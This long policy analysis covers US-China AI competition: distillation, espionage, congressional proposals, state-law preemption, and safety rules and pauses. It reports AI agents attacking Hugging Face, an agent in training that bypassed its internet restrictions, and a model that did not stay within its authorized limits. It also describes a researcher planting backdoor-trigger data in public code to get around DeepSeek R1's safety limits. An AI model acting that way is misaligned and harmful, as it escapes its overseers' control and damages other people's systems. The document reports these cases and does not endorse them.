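If each answer ran to 1,000 words, 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion words, under 1 percent of the trillions of words in a frontier model's training data. But a small amount of good data can matter a lot late in training. Mahmood thought DeepSeek's first effort had probably used only a few thousand samples.

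The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, and Moonshot and DeepSeek together accounted for the remaining three million or so. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came within about five months of the American frontier that April. Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service, so Moonshot may have distilled other companies' models more heavily.

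The case against DeepSeek's R1 is less direct. The Select Committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very likely distilled OpenAI's models unlawfully. Mahmood pointed out that V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. That suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up this habit from the many web pages that contain text written by ChatGPT. In the peer-review exchanges that Nature published with the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, which could include AI-generated text.

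Several American companies have separately reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models. The American companies compete with the ones they accuse, and outsiders cannot check how they traced the accounts. Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, considered the evidence of distillation strong.

Opinions differ on whether distillation is theft. Academics routinely distill commercial models for research, and American companies mostly accept this. All three companies said the Chinese developers had broken their terms of service, which is a breach of contract. Toner thought that recreating a competitor's training data this way could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, and Mahmood called it stealing.

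### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Mahmood made the strongest claim at the Select Committee's hearing on 16 April, writing that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distillation. But he also wrote that it was hard to estimate how much distillation was speeding China up. These statements are hard to reconcile, because knowing that distillation is the main factor requires some estimate of its effect. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from his own think tank, the America First Policy Institute, was less cautious about DeepSeek, calling distillation "clearly critical" to the company's success.

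Chan told the same hearing that the campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain the progress" of Chinese developers. He wrote that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers had published real innovations that American researchers recognized. One was DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the computing power and memory a model needs to process text. Zhipu has since adopted it. Chinese developers have also worked hard on quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model can run on less hardware.

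These examples support Chan because a chatbot's answers do not show how it works inside. A company could distill Claude for years without learning how to build a better attention mechanism. It might learn that from published research or a spy, but that would not be distillation.

The witnesses also disagreed about talent. Mahmood listed it among China's weaknesses, along with money and chips. Weakness in all three would make copying a natural explanation for Chinese success. Alperovitch said both countries had talented researchers, and the House Select Committee on China wrote in an executive summary that China has "some of the best AI engineering talent in the world". If that is right, Chinese companies might stay within several months of the frontier largely through their own work.

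Ro Khanna asked the three witnesses whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced AI. None gave a plain yes, according to Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Chan called it a major issue but said access to compute was "up there". Mahmood was also worried about model weights, which he said America was not in a position to protect. Alperovitch named distillation and American chips together, because Chinese companies use the chips to train on the answers they collect. This suggests that chip controls and defenses against distillation would reinforce each other.

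Toner's judgment seems the most reasonable. She thought distillation helped China at least somewhat but was unlikely to be the main reason it kept up, and that public information was not enough to tell how much it helped.

Better evidence may come from models that American companies have not released, because competitors cannot distill them. At the April hearing, André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had declined to release to the public because hackers could use it. If a Chinese company matched a model like that before anything comparable went on sale, distillation could not explain the match. If Chinese models fell much further behind after American companies blocked bulk questioning of their models, Mahmood's claim would look stronger.

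### Spying on AI companies

In testimony published by CSET, Toner told a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025 that the government had critical interests in protecting AI companies' trade secrets and in knowing what they were building. She said these interests did not need to conflict. A year later she gave the Senate examples of what companies could disclose, including the results of safety tests and how far they had automated their own research. Little of that information would help a competitor build a model.

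In the best-documented espionage case, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had taken more than 2,000 pages, many of them about Google's AI chips and data centers. Mahmood quoted him telling a Chinese chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

Toner gave two other examples. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it developed its technology. Shortly before she testified in April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She did not attribute either breach to China. Mahmood separately cited a Chinese hacking group that had sent OpenAI employees deceptive, highly personalized emails.

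The public evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights is much weaker. Mahmood cited a 2025 report by the security company Gladstone AI, according to which insiders believed that foreign states regularly stole weights, but he named no confirmed case. Companies take the risk seriously. Anthropic's security chief said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the one file that contains its model's weights.

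Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning in July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had lagged far behind the threat. He partly blamed the fight against terrorism after the September 11 attacks, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies.

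A spy inside a company could also damage its models. Mahmood described a Western researcher who planted text in public code repositories, guessing that AI companies would train on it. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and the researcher could then use a hidden trigger to get around the model's safety limits. Mahmood argued that Chinese intelligence, with money and people inside American companies, could do much worse to their models.

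### The proposed remedies

The table gives the latest status reported for each proposal.

| Proposal | Backed by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bar federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models (No Adversarial AI Act) | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | Introduced June 2025 |
| Sanction foreign companies that improperly copy American models (H.R. 8283) | Bill Huizenga | Under consideration in the House in 2026 |
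| Set security standards for AI companies | Congress, in the 2026 defense act | Pentagon had not published them by April 2026 |
| Create a government task force against distillation | Mahmood | Proposed April 2026 |
| Have the FBI help AI companies find and shut down distillers' accounts | Alperovitch | Proposed April 2026 |
| Clarify that antitrust law lets AI companies cooperate on security | Toner | Proposed April 2026; companies already share some information |
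| Protect employees who report security problems (AI Whistleblower Protection Act) | Chuck Grassley | Introduced May 2025; not yet passed in April 2026 |

The No Adversarial AI Act would do little about copying. When Krishnamoorthi announced it, he said the government should not be sending its data to China. That is a good reason to keep agencies off DeepSeek's online service. It is a weaker reason to stop an agency from downloading an open Chinese model and running it on its own computers, although the model might still be biased or contain hidden flaws.

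To address distillation, Huizenga's bill would have the government identify and sanction companies that use improper methods to replicate American models, according to PixelMind AI, a website that summarizes press reports. The Trump administration has also promised a crackdown. But the government would first have to work out who was behind the accounts, and Chan told PBS that finding unauthorized distillation would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". The accounts are hard to spot because they averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, by Anthropic's figures, and a paying customer could easily make that many in a few weeks.

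Stricter checks would catch more distillers but also block more honest customers. Toner warned that measures aimed only at distillation could do more harm than good if they made American products harder to use or took staff away from stopping cyberattacks. She preferred steps that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence about attackers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information about distillation, but she had heard privately that their lawyers advised them to limit this sharing because of antitrust law.

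The 2026 defense act required the Pentagon to write security standards but set no deadline, and the standards cover only companies with Pentagon contracts. Mahmood wanted them within months and suggested extending them to every American frontier developer. Shedd wanted the government to teach most companies about the danger and let them protect their most valuable secrets themselves. Voluntary protection is probably enough when a company would suffer most of the harm from a theft. The case for it is weaker for model weights, because a stolen model could help China's military and the harm would extend well beyond the company.

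Someone in government also has to do this work. Mahmood said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million in total since 2023, although two documents from 2025 alone gave it at least 21 tasks. He suggested funding it at $50 million to $100 million a year. As of July 2026, the White House had told national security agencies to help protect American AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one for quantum research.

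### The cost to Chinese American researchers

Measures against spies inside AI companies raise a different problem. Mahmood told the Select Committee that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China, and that most of them were probably Chinese citizens. He considered this a security risk because China legally requires its citizens to help its intelligence services, and its spies put heavy pressure on researchers abroad.

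On 25 June 2026 Khanna used what appears to be the same figure to argue nearly the opposite. He told the committee that 38 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were of Chinese origin, and that Silicon Valley would not exist without such people. He and John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, accepted that Chinese espionage was real but objected to treating people as suspects because of their ancestry.

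Their main example was the China Initiative, a Justice Department program begun in 2018 and since ended. Yang said its focus had shifted from people working for the Chinese government to scientists who merely had some connection with China. Most cases, he said, involved mistakes on disclosure forms and no espionage charge. He wanted investigators to act on specific evidence of what a person had done. "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," he said (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Toner had used the same image in April, when she asked Congress to make it easier for AI companies to vet employees with access to sensitive secrets.

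Moolenaar replied that he completely agreed with distinguishing the Chinese government from Chinese Americans, and that he wanted to protect Chinese Americans' constitutional rights. Shedd wanted more prosecutions for economic espionage but said they would be based on what people did, not on profiling.

That distinction was harder to keep later in the hearing, according to the transcript from the House Select Committee on China. Khanna read out a social media post by another witness, Michael Lucci of the security nonprofit State Armor, that called for taking citizenship from 1.5 million people born in an American territory and raised in China. Khanna called the post racist. Lucci rejected the charge, saying that everyone else in his household was ethnically Chinese and that he meant people with almost no other connection to the United States. The dispute was not about AI, but it took up Khanna's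 questioning time and continued into other members' turns.

Carson asked Yang whether the government could aggressively combat real infiltration of universities while still protecting Chinese American students and faculty. Yang thought it could. He supported the standard disclosure forms that the first Trump administration had introduced, and training for universities and the FBI on which research was actually sensitive. He also wanted to make it easier for foreign researchers to become citizens and bring their families to America, where Beijing would find it harder to threaten those families. That would reduce the pressure Mahmood described without excluding the researchers.

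According to studies Yang cited, about 75 percent of foreign scientists stay in the United States. Any who left for Chinese companies would take years of experience in American laboratories with them and could legally use much of it in their new jobs.

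## Should Congress speed American AI up?

Export controls and defenses against copying protect the American lead by slowing China down. Congress has also heard proposals to widen the lead by speeding up American AI. Their supporters all talk about winning, but some of the proposals would help companies build better models, while others would get more people to use existing ones.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

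In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the most ambitious proposal. At the top of its 32 recommendations, it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. It wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first.

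The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part is close to Toner's definition of AGI, and the second is closer to what Kokotajlo called superintelligence. The people running a program to build AGI would need to know which of the two they were trying to build.

Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, explained the idea to Axios soon after DeepSeek released R1. Kuiken, who had proposed it to his colleagues, said the program would work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program had also worked through contracts. That partly answers Clark's objection that private companies control frontier AI. But during the war the government also owned the bomb factories and decided what they made, while under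 Kuiken's plan it might only be a very large customer.

The evidence for the race was thin. The commission called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Epoch's index had shown China 14 months behind in AI as recently as that May, although the gap then shrank quickly. Kuiken's argument was mainly precautionary. He told Axios that America should assume China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

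R1 made that advice look wise, but a company built it, and it did not show that Beijing had a national AGI program. Chan later told the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. The possibility of a surprise is a good reason to watch China more closely. To justify a crash program, the commission would also have to show that the program's benefits outweighed its risks.

The program could provoke the competition it was supposed to win. Mahmood warned that Beijing might pool China's chips, and an American program would give it a reason to. Defenders can reply that Beijing would learn little from an announcement by Washington, because American companies already say publicly that they are building AGI. But a program backed by the Pentagon would probably alarm Chinese leaders more than a company's ambitions do.

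Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Schriver worried more about complacency. Neither explained how an American program would keep control of any AGI it built.

The comparison with the bomb has other problems. The first atomic test, in July 1945, showed at once that the weapon worked, whereas AI improves gradually and experts would argue over when it had become AGI. The bomb's designers could also keep it secret, but AI companies earn money by letting millions of people use their models, which makes it possible to distill the models by training others on their outputs.

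Money is probably the least useful thing the government could contribute. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion today. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest more than 20 times that in 2026. The government could do more by protecting the companies from spies, getting them electricity sooner, or combining their chips for one enormous training run. Combining chips might widen the US lead at the frontier, but it would leave fewer chips for everyone else who wants to use AI.

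Congress has not created the program, and the commission has since emphasized other ideas. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. It also asked for an initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, as Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reported.

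The commission's 2026 proposals on AI included independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and proof from chip exporters that sales to China would not use up capacity America needs. Radio Free Asia's summary of the proposals, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), did not mention an AGI program. A summary of 30 recommendations can leave things out, so this does not prove that the commission dropped the idea. If it did, it did so under the idea's original advocates, Schriver and Kuiken, whom the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) lists as chair and vice chair.

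### Better models or wider use?

The other proposals are less dramatic, and most would affect the use of AI before they affected the best models.

| Proposal | What it would help first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| National AGI program | Frontier models | Could provoke a Chinese program |
| Federal rules that override state laws | Diffusion | People could lose state protections |
| Faster permits for power and data centers | Frontier models, then diffusion | Higher electricity bills and local damage |
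| Shared computing for researchers | University research | Benefits take years |
| Exports of American AI | Diffusion abroad | Sends scarce chips overseas, where some may leak to China |
| American open-weight models | Diffusion | Chinese developers could use them too |
| Faster military adoption | Diffusion | Forces could rely on systems that do not work well |

### Overriding state laws

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused more conflict in Congress than any other proposal. Adam Thierer argued for it in April 2025, asking Congress either to replace the almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals then pending with a national framework or to impose a moratorium on them. His model was Congress's approach to the early internet, which combined light regulation with a ten-year moratorium on duplicative or discriminatory internet taxes.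 According to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*, he contrasted America's success with Europe, where stricter rules had produced hardly any notable technology companies.

Europe's example supports the case against strict rules better than the case against a patchwork of different ones. The year before Thierer testified, the European Union adopted a single AI law for all 27 member countries, so it already had much of the uniformity that American companies want.

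Michael Kratsios argued in January 2026 that a patchwork of state AI laws favored "the deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies", according to the transcript in Lima-Strong (2026), *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Large companies can pay lawyers to follow 50 sets of rules, while a startup may give up on some states. But if he is right, preempting state laws would do the least for the companies that build frontier models.

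The industry's own figures also suggest that the main benefit of preemption would be wider use of AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, so the number of proposals greatly exaggerates the burden. American models stayed roughly six months ahead of Chinese ones while states were passing those laws. A state could still slow the development of frontier models if it made companies get approval before training them.

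Members of both parties have opposed blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. The following month, Democrats criticized Kratsios over the order. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

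Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to write a compromise. Their draft of 4 June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of four leading companies twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

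In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which would take 100,000 H100 chips about a month at 40 percent of their peak speed. The bill would bar states from adding requirements for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. By Kratsios's argument, these companies can most easily cope with different state laws.

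On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, which makes her version more likely to advance than the original. But if states can pass stricter laws, companies may still face different rules in different states.

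*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said some states require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, which could give companies a common standard without weakening the rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

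That objection is hard to answer for anyone who believes the dates Congress has heard for AGI. A freeze that began in early 2027 would last until 2030, after most of those dates. States could not respond to new dangers during that time, so protection against them would depend heavily on how good the federal rules were.

### Power, data centers and research

Faster permits would do more for frontier models, since Chan named slow permits as one reason American companies struggle to power their chips. If American computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, opening every new data center six months sooner would give the country 1.8 times as much at any given time (3.3^0.5 ≈ 1.8). That would raise it from about seven times China's to about 13 times. The actual gain would be much smaller, because faster permits do not produce more chips or transformers.

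Congress has made some progress. In September 2026 Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and other senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The bill would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect customers from costs caused by data centers. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance the bill, but still had to consider amendments and hold a final vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

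People who live near data centers may be harder to win over. Voters approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers in the November election, and a federal permit may not help a company that cannot build where it wants to. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, has proposed making data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. That would raise companies' costs, but it might also allow more data centers to be built by reducing local opposition.

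Obernolte's CREATE AI Act is meant to help researchers, many of them at universities, who can't afford frontier-scale computing. It would give a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, which provides them with computing power and data. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that a full version of the resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest that much every day and a half in 2026. The bill would therefore do little for frontier models directly, although university researchers might find new methods, test commercial models, or later join the companies.

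Obernolte, who was promoting the bill in January 2026, also wanted to give CAISI, the government's AI testing center, a basis in law. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that his June draft with Trahan would also have codified existing programs. Haley Stevens, the Michigan Democrat who joined him at the January hearing, was more concerned about budget cuts. She said the 2026 budget cut $325 million and 500 jobs from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. She also defended a NIST program that helps small manufacturers adopt new technology, which is a diffusion policy, though it is not presented as part of a race to AGI.

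Recruiting trained researchers from abroad would bring results sooner than training new ones. When Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked about the roughly 300,000 Chinese citizens studying in the United States, Thierer said America should encourage them to stay, as it had done with talented people from the Soviet Union, and Issa agreed. This would cost little, but it conflicts with the view of Mahmood and others that many Chinese researchers are a security risk.

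The administration has also bought shares in technology companies, including Intel. Zoe Lofgren, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, told Kratsios that this was socialism and contradicted the free-market aims of his plan.

### Selling American AI abroad

Kratsios favors exporting complete AI systems, and in July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program, with help from federal lenders, to support such exports. Kratsios told Congress that the administration was also resisting global AI governance at the United Nations and the G7, and defending American companies against foreign regulation.

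Exports mainly help spread American AI, though the revenue can also pay for better models. Thierer's "nightmare scenario" was that America would leave the export market to China and let Beijing set the world's standards.

But American developers can't use the advanced chips that go to foreign governments and companies. When chips are scarce, an export drive therefore conflicts with the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers first claim on advanced chips. Exports also make smuggling easier, as the Megaspeed case suggests. American companies could reduce both problems by running data centers abroad themselves and selling access to them, but some governments will want to own the machines.

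### An American open-weight model

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that no American open-weight model could compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and titled their first set of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the investigation also examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

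The price gap can be large. Uren (2026) notes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. At OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, open-weight models handled 60 percent of American use in August, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Most of those models were Chinese. The share across the whole economy could be higher or lower, because OpenRouter's figures leave out models that companies run on their own machines and requests sent directly to American developers.

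The committees compared this dependence with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove. The comparison is only partly right, because China cannot switch off a model that an American company has already downloaded, and the company can keep running it for years. But Chinese developers have begun to require separate agreements from some large commercial users, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Under such restrictions, companies that relied on Chinese models would have to keep using old ones or pay more.

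Uren thought the committees were "a bit handwavy" about the security risks but strongly supported an American alternative. He was more worried that Chinese models would win because they were good enough and much cheaper. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. A ban would create demand for American open-weight models, but some users would pay more until good ones existed.

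A very good American open-weight model would also reduce the lead over China. If an American company released one that was three months behind the frontier, any Chinese developer could download it, so China would have a model three months behind even if its own were six months behind. Criminals could also use it. The committees pointed out that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing, and the same would probably be true of an American one.

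The government could avoid much of this by supporting models about six months behind the frontier. These would be good enough for most businesses and would give Chinese developers little they don't already have. Training one could still cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that gives its model away has trouble earning that money back, so the government would probably have to help with grants, computing power or guaranteed purchases.

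### Faster military adoption

Military adoption determines how much of the US lead the armed forces can use, though it would not improve frontier models either. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The sums are small for these companies, and signing a contract is only the first step toward using a model in military operations.

Suppose the Pentagon takes 18 months to put a new model into service, while China's military takes six. If Chinese models are six months behind American ones, Chinese forces would be using models 12 months behind the American frontier, and American forces would be using models 18 months behind it. American soldiers would therefore have worse models than Chinese soldiers, despite America's lead. Cutting the Pentagon's delay by six months would remove that disadvantage. Doubling the American lead to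 12 months would too, but would probably be much harder.

But some of the delay is useful. Mahnken worried that Chinese leaders would start a war because they trusted an AI system that did not work. American commanders could make the same mistake if they used a system before testing it properly. Civilian agencies have also had trouble with the systems they buy. Lofgren asked Kratsios in January whether the government was still paying for xAI's chatbot, Grok, which had been generating sexual images and, in some reported cases, child abuse material. Kratsios said he had not been involved in the purchase.

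## Can the US slow down or set safety rules without losing its lead?

Commanders who test an AI system before using it lose time to an opponent who skips the tests. The US faces a similar choice, and witnesses disagreed about how much time it can spare. Some feared that safety rules would let China take the lead, while others thought the lead would be worth little without such rules. By December 2026, Ro Khanna wanted to stop AGI regardless of which country was ahead.

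### Speed, safety or both

Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, because he was worried about delay. Republicans at the House Oversight Committee's hearing on 2 December 2026 had a narrower objection, which Johnson reported was that the government was not enforcing existing laws. Hacking is already illegal, but American hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to show when a model attacks a company that its developers never told it to attack.

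Jack Clark agreed that America should win, but argued that it also had to make the technology safe. A country gains little by building powerful AI first if it then loses control of that AI.

Mark Beall wanted fewer rules for most AI and stronger ones for the most dangerous kind. In his written statement to the Select Committee, Beall (2025) called for "deregulation and acceleration", but also compared the race to superintelligence with the Cuban missile crisis and said that "we may need a treaty". He favored sensible early rules because Congress might overreact if it waited for a disaster. At a House roundtable in April 2026, he warned that America could lose its edge if Congress did not act on the main national security concerns, AP reported. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat there, doubted that Congress would act in time.

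Some people worry about controlling AI for reasons other than extinction. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried at the same roundtable that an AI system might stop the US military from using lethal force because it considered the action immoral. A military needs to know what its systems will do, regardless of its leaders' views on AGI.

Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing each other towards superintelligence" by trying to automate AI research. If they succeeded, he said, each could have groups of AI agents hundreds of times larger than the group of about a thousand that attacked the website Hugging Face that July. He said the people in charge would be like a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AI. If he is right that the companies are mainly racing each other rather than China, a law that slowed both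 equally would relieve much of the pressure on them, although they would still lose time to China.

### How much lead would rules cost?

How much of its lead the US would lose depends on whether a rule delays the release of models or the work on them. Suppose American models are six months ahead, and every new model has to spend a month with outside testers before release. If companies work on their next models during testing, each model comes out a month late, so the lead measured by release dates falls to five months and stays there.

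A rule that stops the work itself shrinks the lead every year. If American companies had to stop training for one month in every four, they would make nine months of progress a year while China made 12. They would lose the six-month lead in two years.

| Rule for American companies | Effect on a six-month lead, if China keeps its pace |
|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Almost none |
| One month of outside testing before each release | Falls once, to five months |
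| No training for one month in every four | Gone after two years |
| Work at half speed | Gone after one year |

China might also slow down if the US did, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models. If they depended entirely on copying released models, a month's delay in America would delay them by a month too, and the lead would stay at six months. Helen Toner's view is that copying helps China somewhat but isn't the main reason it keeps up. If she is right, a month's delay would probably shorten the lead, but by less than a month.

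Khanna argued on CBS's *Face the Nation* in September 2026 that copying was also a reason to regulate American models, since some of their safeguards would then protect the world. This is optimistic, because although a developer that copies a model's answers may also copy some of its refusals, anyone who downloads the new model can remove such safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

Most of the rules Congress is discussing belong in the first two rows of the table. In December, AP listed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and transparency as the leading proposals. Some lawmakers also want certain companies to keep a "kill switch", a reliable way to shut a system down. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models were getting harder to oversee. An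 audit that takes a month may therefore take longer as models improve.

### The pauses of 2026

The two leading American AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, both slowed some of their work in 2026, which provides a small test of whether the US can slow down without losing its lead. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI held back its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

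In September, OpenAI also paused further training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An agent in training had bypassed its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

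Chinese companies did not catch up as a result of the pauses. The best Chinese models were about five months behind in April, before the pauses, and about six and a half months behind in December, after them.

That is weak evidence that the US can slow down without losing ground. Two weeks is only about a twelfth of a six-month lead, and estimates of the lead have changed by two or three months within a year. The models released in the autumn had probably done much of their training before the pauses, so some of the effect may not appear until 2027. Shortages of advanced chips also reportedly delayed Chinese releases. The national lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, and when OpenAI paused, Anthropic and Google could still release theirs. A law that stopped all of them at once would reduce the lead more.

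The pauses do support a more modest claim, that the US can lose a few weeks without losing its lead. They also support Clark's argument, because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over poor control even though no law required it to. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Voluntary pauses are less useful when a company has a strong reason not to pause. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman agreed. Later that month they or their companies joined other technology executives in an unenforceable accord with Trump, who called it "almost like a constitution". The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their tools from unintentionally hacking other systems, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026).

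### The September shadow hearing

Khanna held his first shadow hearing on AI by video on 23 September, the day before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at the White House. It was meant to promote an agreement with China to pace AI development and deal with shared dangers such as losing control of AI. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP called it the first hearing of its kind. All 11 of them urged Trump that day to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi.

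Khanna wanted the agreement to be binding, enforceable and verifiable. In December, according to IANS, he repeated his five principles for it: worldwide pauses on recursive self-improvement and on AGI, compulsory kill switches and audits, and verification strong enough to make Beijing comply.

He had already asked DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to join American companies in slowing down until safeguards caught up, but none answered by his deadline of 22 September. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026) describes the letters he sent a week later to the heads of the three companies. He asked whether they were building self-improving AI, when they expected to reach AGI or superintelligence, how they could shut such systems down, and how they tested models before release. He also asked whether they would accept independent inspections and work with American scientists on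 ways to check compliance.

Khanna wrote that the companies' refusal to take part strengthened the case for a treaty between governments. Their silence is weak evidence of their plans, though, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to answer an American congressman on national policy without Beijing's approval. Khanna told CBS that the earlier letters were requests for information, not a solution.

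Khanna also wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to ask for two assessments. One would cover America's ability to respond if people lost control of an advanced AI system. The other would cover how well Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understand that danger and others, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. The second assessment would be particularly useful, because a government that fears losing control of AI has its own reason to keep an agreement. Khanna also wanted American agencies to develop ways to monitor Chinese AI companies, which they would need with or without a treaty.

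### The December shadow hearing

The second hearing took place in early December in a House office building. The three witnesses were Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence; Ben Angel Chang, founding chief executive of the Center for American Continuity; and Janet Egan, who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress. The Democrats planned to ask them about automated cyberattacks, weaknesses in frontier models, the rapid progress of Chinese AI, and AGI. IANS named the witnesses but devoted its report to Khanna's remarks.

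Bourgon had already given the Senate his views three years earlier, at a forum on "doomsday scenarios". In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI, and that the approach governments had taken to new technology for the past fifty years would not work for it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he has since discussed tracking chips, limiting training runs, inspections and an agreement with China, most of which Khanna's treaty would need.

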